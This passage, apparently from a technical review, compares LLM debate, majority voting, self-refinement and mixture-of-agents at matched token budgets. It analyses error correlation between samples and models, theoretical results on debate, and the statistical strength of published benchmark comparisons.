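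Tran and Kiela then derive a result about error rates from this. A predictor with the full context could generate the messages itself and apply the same rule to them as any predictor that reads only the messages, so it could match that predictor's error rate. The best predictor with the full context is therefore at least as good as the best predictor with only the messages.

The proof is valid, but it compares the best possible predictors, which can carry out any amount of computation. The treasure-chest question fixes the answer at 595, so a perfect predictor would give that answer without a chain-of-thought, a vote or a debate. A chain-of-thought is produced from the question, so by the same inequality it adds no information about the answer either. Yet models need it. In the fitted curve above, cutting Qwen2.5-7B from 1,808 tokens to 208 lowers its accuracy from 87% to 17%, although the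 question is the same. The extra tokens supply computation, which the inequality does not measure. The proof also doesn't include token budgets, so it cannot show which method makes the best use of one.

The inequality also compares the full context with the messages alone, which matches a pipeline whose last call receives only a summary. In most debates, though, each agent receives the original question along with the messages. An ideal predictor given both does exactly as well as one given the question alone, so the inequality implies no advantage for the single agent in those debates.

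Another premise is that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela relax this premise themselves by introducing a degraded context, which is what an agent effectively has to work with when it overlooks relevant facts. The messages may contain more information than this degraded context, though never more than the full one. A call that extracts the important facts could then help the call that answers.

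This reply holds only if extraction reduces the degradation, for instance by giving each worker a shorter passage, or if the workers miss different facts. If the extracting call reads the same long input and misses the same facts, its messages also come from the degraded context, and the inequality applies again.

Agents may also start with different evidence, and messages can then give an agent facts it didn't have. In many debates, however, the agents all receive the same material. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of panels that check claims against sources, points out that discussion among such agents cannot reveal a source that none of them received.

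### Conditions under which debate can win

In Zhu and colleagues' version, each agent states its confidence along with its answer, and the others add that number to the answer's weight instead of adding 1. If agents tend to state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong, expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. Suppose the five agents that start at 60% state a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.6 when wrong. One round then raises expected belief to 63.7%. If the confidence levels are reversed, it falls to 56.2%.

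The theorem's prediction therefore depends on whether agents are more confident when they are right. Zhu and colleagues note that language models are often highly confident when they are wrong, and they used reinforcement learning to train their agents to state better-calibrated confidence and to use other agents' confidence. Their theorem supports good confidence scores more than it supports discussion, because a program could use the same scores to weight an ordinary vote without any messages. However, they compared their method with unweighted votes.

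Choi and colleagues similarly conclude from their own theorem that debate needs an update rule that favors right answers. In one experiment, they froze each agent's answer once it was correct. This requires the answer key, so they also tried a version that doesn't, in which agents keep an answer that matches the majority.

Zhu and colleagues also propose starting the debate with more varied answers. Their method samples ten answers and keeps a set of five with as many distinct answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%. Their proof that the method makes debate more successful assumes that having more distinct starting answers never lowers a debate's chance of success.

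That assumption can fail. Suppose the ten samples for the treasure chest are seven of the correct answer, 595, and one each of 560, 225 and 630. Keeping the four distinct answers and one more 595 reduces the correct share from 70% to 40%. If agents only count answers, this lowers their expected belief in 595. Variety helps when the most common answer is wrong, or when agents can recognize a correct solution among several. Selecting for variety also requires five extra samples, which could have gone into a larger vote.

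The strongest theoretical result in favor of debate is a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), restated in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026). In this model, each response is evidence about a hidden concept, such as the correct way to read the problem. For each possible concept, an agent multiplies together the probabilities of all the responses, then gives more weight to the concepts that explain them best. Unlike in a vote, one convincing solution can outweigh two weak ones.

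For example, suppose two readings of the treasure-chest problem seem equally likely at first. Two agents give wrong solutions, each 1.5 times as likely under the mistaken reading as under the correct one. A third gives a clear solution that is 4 times as likely under the correct reading. The odds for the correct reading are then 4 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), so its probability is 64%, even though the right answer would lose a vote by two to one.

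The theorem requires at least one opening response that fits the true concept better than any alternative, along with some regularity conditions. Under these conditions, the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a vote on the opening answers. The first requirement in effect assumes that the agents can tell good reasoning from bad when they read it. That may be realistic when a solution is much easier to check than to find, but it is less realistic when the question is about a fact the model has learned wrongly.

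The theorem also assumes that responses are independent once the concept is fixed, so an agent treats each one as fresh evidence. Shared errors break this assumption. Suppose each of the two wrong solutions is 2.5 times as likely under the mistaken reading as under the correct one. If the agent counts them separately, they outweigh the good solution and reduce the probability of the correct reading to 39%. But if the second only repeats the first one's mistake, it adds no evidence, and the probability should be 62%. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model to explain why debate can strengthen a correct hypothesis when responses are diverse and reinforce a shared misconception when they are correlated.

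The theorems of Hu and Choi are compatible, as Yoa and colleagues point out. Discussion has no expected effect when equal agents count one another's answers, but it can help when one response contains recognizably better information.

### What assigned roles would have to change

In all of these models, a role prompt that makes calls different helps only if it also lowers error correlation, makes individual answers more accurate or improves the choice among them. Yoa and colleagues assign one agent as a leader that revises its answer after reading supporters' messages, and they show that this arrangement generally breaks the symmetry behind the martingale theorem. The proof that discussion is neutral then no longer applies, so discussion could help or harm. Their proof of a gain also assumes that supporters sometimes supply a correct and convincing response, that the leader benefits when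 they do, and that it loses nothing on average when they don't.

Lower correlation makes each vote worth more. If different roles reduce ρ from 0.3 to 0.1, five calls are worth 3.6 independent votes instead of 2.3. On the two-answer question, a fall in individual accuracy from 60% to about 58% cancels this gain. *More Debate, Same Evidence* warns that shared priors can keep errors highly correlated, so roles played by the same model may not reduce correlation much. Nguyen and colleagues derive a separate ceiling for calls to different models. If ρ is 0.3 between copies of one model and 0.1 between two models, an evenly mixed group can be worth up to 5 votes, compared with 3.3 for a group of copies.

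Raising the accuracy of each call can improve a vote more than adding any number of calls. At ρ = 0.3, raising each call's accuracy from 60% to 65% takes a five-call vote from about 62% to 68%, which is above the ceiling that unlimited votes could reach at 60%. A fact extractor or a critic could therefore be worth its tokens without voting. Suppose five calls use the same number of tokens each, and two of them become helpers, leaving three solvers to vote. To make up for the two lost votes, the helpers need to raise solver accuracy from 60% to about 61% if the solvers' votes have a correlation of 0.3, or to 62.5% if the votes are independent. The more correlated the votes are, the less a helper has to improve accuracy to replace one. These figures leave out the tokens used to read the helpers' messages, which would increase the improvement needed.

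Better selection matters most when the right answer is present but outnumbered. With five independent calls at 60% accuracy, at least one is right 99% of the time, while the majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. A judge that always recognized a correct answer would therefore reach 99%. To beat the vote, a judge has to choose correctly on more than 69% of the questions where at least one candidate is correct. If both methods use the same number of tokens, the judge has to do better than that, because the tokens it uses could have gone to more votes.

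## How redundant sampled answers are in practice

Loo measured what extra reasoning paths add for two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both were tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems. Another model call, rather than a vote-counting program, read all the paths and chose the answer with the most agreement.

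On MATH-500, Pro scored 98% with one path, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Flash-Lite's accuracy rose up to about ten paths and fell slightly after fifteen. With twenty paths, it scored 1.6 points higher than with one on MATH-500 and 0.4 points higher on HotpotQA. Token use grew almost in proportion to the number of paths, so twenty paths used about 20 times as many tokens as one.

These differences are too small to reveal much about the shape of the curve. Flash-Lite's results come from only 250 questions, so a difference of 0.4 points is one question. Loo also suggests that the tests may have been too easy. Pro had only two points left to gain after its first path, so its curve would have flattened even if its samples had been fully independent.

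### What an extra correct answer costs

In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 496 GSM8K problems nine times each, then averaged over every smaller set of those answers to get a smooth curve. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) drew 32 samples per problem from six open reasoning models. They took hard problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and easier ones from MATH-500 and another contest.

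The last column of this table shows the number of extra paths divided by the number of extra correct answers. For example, going from one path to three on 100 questions adds 200 paths. If accuracy rises by 1.2 points, each extra correct answer takes about 170 extra paths.

| Model and test | Paths | Gain (points) | Extra paths per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 1 to 3 | 1.2 | 170 |
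| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 3 to 15 | 0.4 | 3,000 |
| Flash-Lite, MATH-500 | 1 to 20 | 1.6 | 1,190 |
| Flash-Lite, HotpotQA | 1 to 20 | 0.4 | 4,750 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 1 to 3 | 0.6 | 320 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 3 to 9 | 0.7 | 810 |
| Six open models, AIME | 1 to 32 | 14.3 | 220 |
| Six open models, easier problems | 1 to 32 | 2.7 | 1,150 |

Later paths add fewer correct answers per path than earlier ones, but the difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. Sampling 32 paths on AIME took fewer paths per correct answer gained than the first two extra paths did on GSM8K.

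Sampling hard problems is less efficient when measured in tokens, because wrong samples are longer. In Park and colleagues' data, correct samples averaged 5,575 tokens, wrong ones 16,128, and those that never reached an answer 31,319. The wrong and unfinished samples made up 9.5% of all samples but used about 27% of the tokens.

### How often samples agree

Extra reasoning traces add little when they end in an answer the model has already given. *DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated 16 traces per problem with each of four models, on more than 100 problems from MATH-500, AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each set of 16, it compared the final answers in all 120 pairs of traces. On average, more than 80% of the pairs matched. For one model, GLM-4.5-Air, 94.5% did.

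The paper's abstract infers from the share of matching pairs that over 80% of *traces* give identical answers, and its introduction infers that over 80% of the computation is wasted. Neither conclusion follows. If 14 of the 16 traces agree and the other two each give a different answer, 88% of the traces agree but only 76% of the pairs match. An average of 80% matching pairs could also come from complete agreement on four problems out of five and none on the fifth, where a vote might be useful.

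Other measurements also show high agreement, at least for strong models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Six larger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions. Two small models did so on only 35% and 45%. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured agreement between repeated scores from the same model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.886 to 0.969, even at a temperature of 1.

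If five paths for the treasure chest problem all end in the correct answer, 595, the last four did not change the result. But nobody could know that after the first path, and the agreement is a reason to trust the answer.

How well agreement among samples predicts a correct answer varies widely. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which 53 students had collected with their own prompts, 50 samples at a time. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed, so strong agreement added little evidence that the answer was right. It added more for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with a chain-of-thought prompt, whose accuracy rose from 58% overall to 72% when agreement was strong. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement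 came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

### Error correlation within one model

Two calls can agree often even when their errors are unrelated. If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree on at least 90% of questions. To measure the error correlation ρ, a researcher needs to know how often both calls fail on the same question.

Liu measured it for three small models on two tasks that ask for a bare yes or no, with 8,192 questions per task, five calls per question and three temperatures. The values of ρ ranged from 0.23 to 0.98. These are the results for two of the models on one of the tasks, deciding whether two questions are duplicates:

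| Model | Temperature | Accuracy of one call (%) | ρ | Gain from five votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 65.3 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.0 | 62.2 | 0.43 | +1.92 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 60.2 | 0.23 | +2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 81.2 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 81.2 | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 80.9 | 0.86 | +0.04 |

Qwen's samples at a temperature of 1 count as at most 1.1 votes under the formula for effective votes, however many are drawn. Llama's samples become much less redundant as the temperature rises, but each one becomes less accurate. Voting over five Llama samples at a temperature of 2 gives about 62.7% accuracy, which is lower than that of a single call at 0.2.

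Changing the prompt can have the same drawback. In another of Liu's tests, each call to Phi-4-mini used one of eight wordings of the question, chosen at random, at a temperature of 2. This gave a ρ of 0.25, and three votes raised accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2%. But a single call with one fixed, direct prompt scored 84.3% on the same questions. Role prompts also change the wording from call to call, so a low correlation between roles would not be enough to justify using them.

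In Liu's GSM8K experiment, which used Qwen3-14B with thinking mode off, the first two calls were both right on 441 problems, both wrong on 32 and split on 23. The correlation between calls, ρ, is therefore about 0.71, which makes nine samples worth about 1.3 independent votes. Nguyen and colleagues give a ρ of only 0.36 for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the same test. Correlation depends on the model, the task and the settings, so a value from one paper is a poor guide to another system.

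Two calls per question are enough to estimate roughly how much voting can add. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each call is right with probability q. Two calls then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and going from one vote to three changes accuracy by q(1 − q)(2q − 1). Since 2q − 1 is at most 1, the gain cannot exceed half the disagreement rate. On the other yes-or-no task, two calls to Qwen2.5-7B at its lowest temperature disagreed on 0.6% of questions, so three votes could add at most about 0.3 percentage points. Liu also proves that three votes must improve average accuracy if two calls disagree more than twice as often as they are both wrong.

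### Shared mistakes between models

Even different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

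These chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong option attracted 70% of the errors and the other two 15% each, two models that erred independently would still pick the same one 54% of the time when both erred. Much of the overlap on Helm could therefore come from some wrong options being more plausible than others rather than from similarities between the models, though the wrong votes concentrate on one answer in either case.

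On Helm, agreement on errors was about 2 points higher for models from the same company, and more than 5 points higher with each increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and includes the probability each model gives to every option. In a preliminary analysis, instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) made the trend stronger.

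Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ between nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average ρ was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. The vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, so agreement between these models was a useful but far from conclusive sign of correctness. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

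*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results from a test of 15 models. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one candidate answer was correct on 98.4% of questions (the oracle accuracy).

The paper's conclusion that the models collectively know nearly all the answers, and that voting fails to recover them, relies on oracle accuracy, which is a weak test of knowledge when there are many candidate answers and few options. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The same problem affects a result in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), where each of 130 four-option GPQA questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Lucky guesses are much rarer when a model has to write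 out its own answer. On MATH-500, 5.2% of the problems were missed by all 17 models tested.

### Four kinds of question

Whether extra samples are wasted depends on the question:

- On easy questions, every sample is right. The extra samples add confidence but cannot change the answer. Most of GPT-5's samples on the law school test were of this kind.
- On some questions, the samples share one mistake, and more of them only make the wrong answer look more certain. On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's data, GPT-4.1 showed at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of its samples correct, whichever student ran the test. For GPT-4.1 mini with a chain-of-thought prompt, the share was 8%.
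- On contested questions, the samples differ but the right answer is the most common, so votes help. In Ku's test, voting corrected GPT-5's first answer on 18 questions and never spoiled a right one.
- On other questions, a correct answer appears but loses the vote. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the most common answer among a model's 32 samples was 2, although the correct answer, 9, was also among them. For one of Ku's small models, voting corrected 98 first answers but spoiled 58.

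Park and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how common these are:

| Outcome with 32 samples | AIME (%) | Easier problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer wins the vote | 75.0 | 96.5 |
| The right answer appears but loses | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| No sample is right | 16.9 | 0.9 |

The first row combines easy and contested questions. A single sample was right 60.7% of the time on AIME and 93.8% on the easier problems, so contested questions make up a much larger share of the first row for AIME. The last row includes both problems on which the samples made many different mistakes and problems on which they made the same one.

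### What roles could recover

When a correct answer loses the vote, a judge could in principle still pick it. A perfect judge would score 8.1 points higher than the vote on AIME and 2.6 points higher on the easier problems. Ku found some evidence that a judge can recover outvoted answers. On a separate 77-question test, a small model trained to score reasoning against official explanations picked the right answer on nine questions that the vote got wrong, even though only one or two of the five samples had given it. A judge that has only a role prompt lacks that training.

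If every sample shares a mistake, a judge has no right answer to choose, so a critic or fact extractor would have to lead the model to a new one. Assigned roles have the clearest chance to help on these questions because more samples help little, but a critic based on the same model may miss the mistake too. Studies of shared errors between models do not settle whether it would. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) points out that these studies compare independent answers to the same question, and that *Great Models Think Alike* lists pairing a generator with a verifier as untested.

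Assigned roles cannot improve accuracy on easy questions, and they save tokens there only if they need fewer calls than the vote. A pipeline that sends every question through a solver, a critic and a judge uses two of its three calls on each easy question to check an answer that was already right.

The studies did not test roles with the same number of tokens, so none of these measurements shows that roles would make better use of them. A critic can also make the model abandon a right answer. GPT-5's first answers on the law school test were right on 1,009 questions and wrong on 28, and voting fixed 18 of the wrong ones using four extra samples per question. A critic that wrongly overturned 1% of the right answers would lose about 10 of them, so it would have to fix all 28 wrong ones to do as well as voting.

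## Equal-budget tests of self-consistency, debate and self-refinement

When all the agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, debate differs from self-consistency only in that the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Comparing the two at equal budget therefore shows whether tokens are better spent on communication or on more samples. In 2024, Wang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They allowed every method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting input and output. Self-consistency drew 20 samples. Debate used six agents for three rounds, or 18 calls. Reflexion, which retries after criticizing its own answer, made up to ten attempts.

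Self-consistency did best on four of the five datasets, three in mathematics and one in common sense, and matched the other methods on the fifth, HotpotQA. The first round of a six-agent debate is six samples, so the two methods were identical for the first six calls. After that, self-consistency improved steadily, while debate gained less. Debate also used many more tokens because the agents had to read the earlier rounds.

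The team also measured the entropy of GPT-3.5's answers in each round, which is zero when all the agents agree and rises as their answers spread out. Entropy fell with every round of debate. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents that read one another's mistakes build on them and settle on a wrong answer. The drop in entropy alone can't confirm this, because entropy also falls when agents converge on the right answer.

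These results are weak evidence about small differences between methods, because each dataset had only 100 questions and the paper gives no margins of error. *Sample More, Reflect Less* estimates that, on a test of that size, a 95% interval around the difference between two methods would extend 3 to 8 points either way. Later studies are more careful, but most use much smaller models than GPT-4.

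### Voting compared with debating

Choi and colleagues ran groups of five agents on seven tests. Their vote counted only the five opening answers. The debates went on from there for two, three or five more rounds, so even the shortest made 15 calls to the vote's five. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
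| Vote among five opening answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting beat debate with a third of the calls, but much of its lead came from the arithmetic test. On that test, Qwen scored 99.0% by voting and 76.0% after two rounds of debate, the reverse of what Du and colleagues found with ChatGPT. Without arithmetic, Qwen averaged 73.2% by voting and 73.4% by two-round debate. Debate improved Qwen's score on commonsense questions (85.7% against 83.0%) but lowered it on GSM8K (88.7% against 94.0%). With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points without arithmetic.

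*Think More or Read More?* covers far more settings. The researchers tested five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four tests of 500 questions each. They used seven context windows, from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and groups of two to eight agents, for a total of 980 combinations. In the debates, each agent answered, read all its peers' answers and revised once. Self-consistency used the same window and number of agents, but the agents exchanged no messages.

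Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of these settings. Many of the differences were small, so the team also ran a paired test on each setting. Self-consistency was significantly better in 57% of settings, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and the other 42.5% showed no clear difference. If the two methods were equally good, a conventional significance test would favor debate by chance in about 2.5% of settings.

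The team matched the window and the group size, not total tokens. Debate used more tokens because debaters answered twice and read their peers' answers, and a vote using as many tokens could have drawn more samples. However, results at the smallest windows exaggerate debate's weakness. At 1,200 tokens, self-consistency led by 42 points, largely because many debaters had only 64 tokens left to answer. Leaving out those cases reduces the lead to 13.7 points. Across all windows, with debate at its best group size for each, self-consistency averaged 69.4% and debate 67.8%.

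In a further experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the researchers raised the window to as much as 32,000 tokens and let each method use its best group size. The gap was under one point at 6,000 tokens and the methods were indistinguishable beyond that, so debate caught up but did not pull ahead. Both methods scored about 94%, though, which limited how far either could outscore the other.

### Peer messages compared with revising alone

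Debate gives a model both a chance to revise its answer and its peers' messages, so a comparison with plain voting doesn't separate their effects. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated them by having ten copies of a model answer, revise twice and then vote. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine before revising. In the self-correction condition, it was reminded only of its own previous answer, and in a third condition it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts larger and less common numbers into grade-school math problems, and MMLU-Hard, which has difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

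| Test and model | Debate (%) | Self-correction (%) | Unrelated messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored lower than self-correction in every row, although it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. It also scored lower than the condition with unrelated messages in five of the six rows, so the content of the peers' messages seems to have added nothing useful. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated messages, which were worked solutions to other problems, may themselves have helped with arithmetic.

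Some of these gaps are fragile. Qwen's GSM-Hard result comes from 1,017 problems, but the others come from only 100 questions each. The significance tests treat three runs on the same questions as if they were separate questions, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Even so, neither of Llama's differences is significant. Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard disappeared when the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, where debate scored 61.7% and self-correction scored 60.0%.

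The limit on output length mattered even more. With a limit of 350 tokens per reply, Ministral's debates scored 26 points below self-correction on MMLU-Hard, because 82% of the debaters' final replies were cut off before they stated an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3 points.

Communication between agents produced one large gain, in a group that mixed two models. Five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard when they debated and 50.0% when they revised their answers separately. Debates among copies of a single model had scored 39.3% and 20.7%. The GSM-Hard result for the mixed group comes from 100 problems, and on MMLU-Hard the same group scored lower with debate (48.0%) than without it (54.5%).

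Debate looks better when compared with a single call. A single Qwen agent, given ten times the usual output limit and told to check its work, scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens, level with ten agents correcting themselves. On GSM-Hard, the same approach reached only 43.5%, well below debate. *Think More or Read More?* found a similar limit. A single agent allowed up to 8,192 tokens stopped after about 275 on GSM8K and 535 on MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult multiple-choice test, and debate beat it by 0.2 to 9.9 points. These models did not reason for longer when given a larger limit, so using more tokens required more calls. Self-consistency gave the same advantage without any messages between agents.

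### How agents lose correct answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna's records show more directly that debaters can lose right answers as they converge. For 57% of GSM-Hard problems, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer in the opening round. After two rounds of revision, that share fell to 53% with debate and rose to 67% with self-correction. Ministral debaters abandoned a right answer 70% of the time they had one.

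The clearest cases are the 100 runs in which Ministral's agents succeeded with self-correction but failed with debate. In 96 of them, at least one debater started with the right answer. In 56, a majority did, so a vote before the debate would have solved them.

Qwen's debaters behaved differently on the same test, abandoning 6.9% of their right answers and correcting 18.8% of their wrong ones. By the end, individual debaters were right slightly more often than agents that had revised alone (56.1% against 54.0%). But the debaters mostly agreed with one another, so voting added less than three points to their accuracy. It added seven points for the agents that had revised alone, putting them ahead, 61.0% to 58.8%.

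Starting with more varied answers didn't prevent convergence. At a temperature of 0.4, an average of 58% of Qwen's agents gave the most common answer to a GSM-Hard problem before the debate, and 84% did so afterward. At 0.7, agreement started at 50% and still reached 83%. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B, agreement reached 97%, and no group changed its answer between the second and third rounds, so the last round of calls was wasted. Debate scored 58.6% in that test and self-correction scored 63.0%.

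The paper reports that up to 85.5% of agents adopted their peers' most common answer. This overstates how many switched to that answer because, according to the paper's appendices, the measure counts every agent whose answer matches the majority, including any that had already reached it independently.

The agents also read more than they needed to. When each Qwen agent read responses from two peers instead of nine, token use fell by more than half, and accuracy on GSM-Hard was 59.7%, compared with 58.8%. Groups reading two peers' responses still used more tokens than self-correcting groups and were no more accurate.

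### Self-refinement and Reflexion

*Sample More, Reflect Less* provides the most closely token-matched comparison for methods in which a model reconsiders its own work. The study drew 16 independent samples per question and used them to calculate the accuracy of votes of many sizes, giving a curve of accuracy against generated tokens. Each method could then be compared with a vote using exactly the same number of tokens, with an interval for the paired difference. The study tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500.

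No method, including debate, reliably beat repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. Methods did reliably worse in ten comparisons, all of which had the model inspect its own output. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after correcting for the 36 comparisons, but self-inspection scored lower than repeated sampling in all 18 comparisons that tested it. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine and a forced version of Reflexion scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below a vote with the same token budget. That budget doesn't count the earlier drafts the model has to read when using these methods.

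The forced version was necessary because ordinary Reflexion retries only when the model labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled every answer correct and never retried, so its good accuracy for the tokens it used was that of a single chain-of-thought.

Other studies also found little benefit from refinement. In *Think More or Read More?*, writing three drafts in the smallest window lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 44.3 points compared with the first draft. The largest improvement in any window was 6.7 points, and several combinations of model and test showed none. These improvements are the best results picked out afterward, so a user who had to choose the settings in advance would probably gain less.

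This seems to conflict with the success of self-correction in *The Cost of Consensus*. Voting can't explain that success, because Qwen reached 61.0% on GSM-Hard with self-correction, while even a perfect choice among its ten opening answers would have scored only 39.7%. A likely reason is that the opening prompt asked for no more than four lines of reasoning, so the revisions may have added steps that a normal chain-of-thought would have included from the start. The researchers did not test this explanation.

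### A result in favor of communication

Wunderlich and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They compared 34 settings of self-consistency, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents, at budgets up to about 20 times that of a single chain-of-thought. The single chain scored 64.3%, and self-refinement did worse. At their best settings, self-consistency scored 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

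The team measured cost as estimated running time. On the hardware they assumed, their formulas imply that generating a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, so reading other agents' answers takes relatively little time. The table shows how much the choice of cost measure matters. Accuracies are from the paper. Costs are multiples of a single chain's cost, calculated for the 200-token question and 300-token replies used earlier, with output tokens priced at five times input tokens.

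| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calls | Running time | Money | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 64.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture-of-agents, 3 proposers, 2 layers | 70.1 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Debate, 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 | 8 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 17.6 |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 68.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 49 |

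The most accurate setting uses a lot of resources by any measure, and it uses as many total tokens as a 49-sample vote. The small mixture-of-agents result is more important because it scored slightly higher than the ten-sample vote and used fewer resources on every measure. A 20-sample vote did no better than the ten-sample vote, so the lower score was not simply due to too few samples.

Each score has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way, and the paper gives no intervals for the differences. Debate leads self-consistency by 13 questions out of 1,000. In a paired test, that lead would be significant only if there were fewer than about 44 questions on which only one of the two methods was right, which is unlikely for methods that sample at random. Mixture-of-agents leads by 27 questions, which would be significant if there were fewer than about 190 such questions.

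The comparison also picks each method's best result on the same questions used to report it. The plots show 15 settings for mixture-of-agents and 12 for debate, but only three vote sizes. If all the settings of a method were equally good and chance moved each score by about one point, the best of 15 would overstate the method's accuracy by about 1.7 points on average, and the best of three by about 0.8. This 0.9-point difference could account for roughly a third of the 2.7-point lead.

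The wider pattern is harder to attribute to chance. Wunderlich and colleagues report that mixture-of-agents was generally more efficient than self-consistency across its settings, and that it worked best with one more proposer than layers. All three such settings on MMLU-Pro were on the Pareto front, meaning no other setting was at least as accurate in less time. Two of the three were also on the front with the 70B model on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro.

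To see where extra computation helped, the team had the 70B model answer each question 20 times and sorted the questions by how often it succeeded:

| Difficulty | Share of single chains correct | One chain (%) | 1–5 times the cost (%) | 15–20 times the cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Over 75% | 94.4 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| Medium | 25–75% | 53.0 | 58.6 | 61.5 |
| Hard | Under 25% | 8.4 | 13.6 | 17.4 |

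More than half of the gain came by the time the budget had grown fivefold, and the gain on easy questions was small at any budget. The figures combine all the methods, so they can't show whether communication helped most on hard questions. That is plausible, because a vote rarely selects a correct answer that the model reaches only 8% of the time.

Model size mattered more than the choice of method. On MMLU-Pro, every setting of the 8B model scored below 53%, well under one chain from the 70B model, although some of those settings took longer to run. In the largest mixture-of-agents, replacing the 70B aggregator with the 8B model lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%. Replacing the proposers instead lowered it to 52.9%, so a strong aggregator could not make up for weak proposals. Weak proposers did not add useful variety either. Three large and two small proposers over four layers scored 67.5%,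 less than three large ones alone over two layers.

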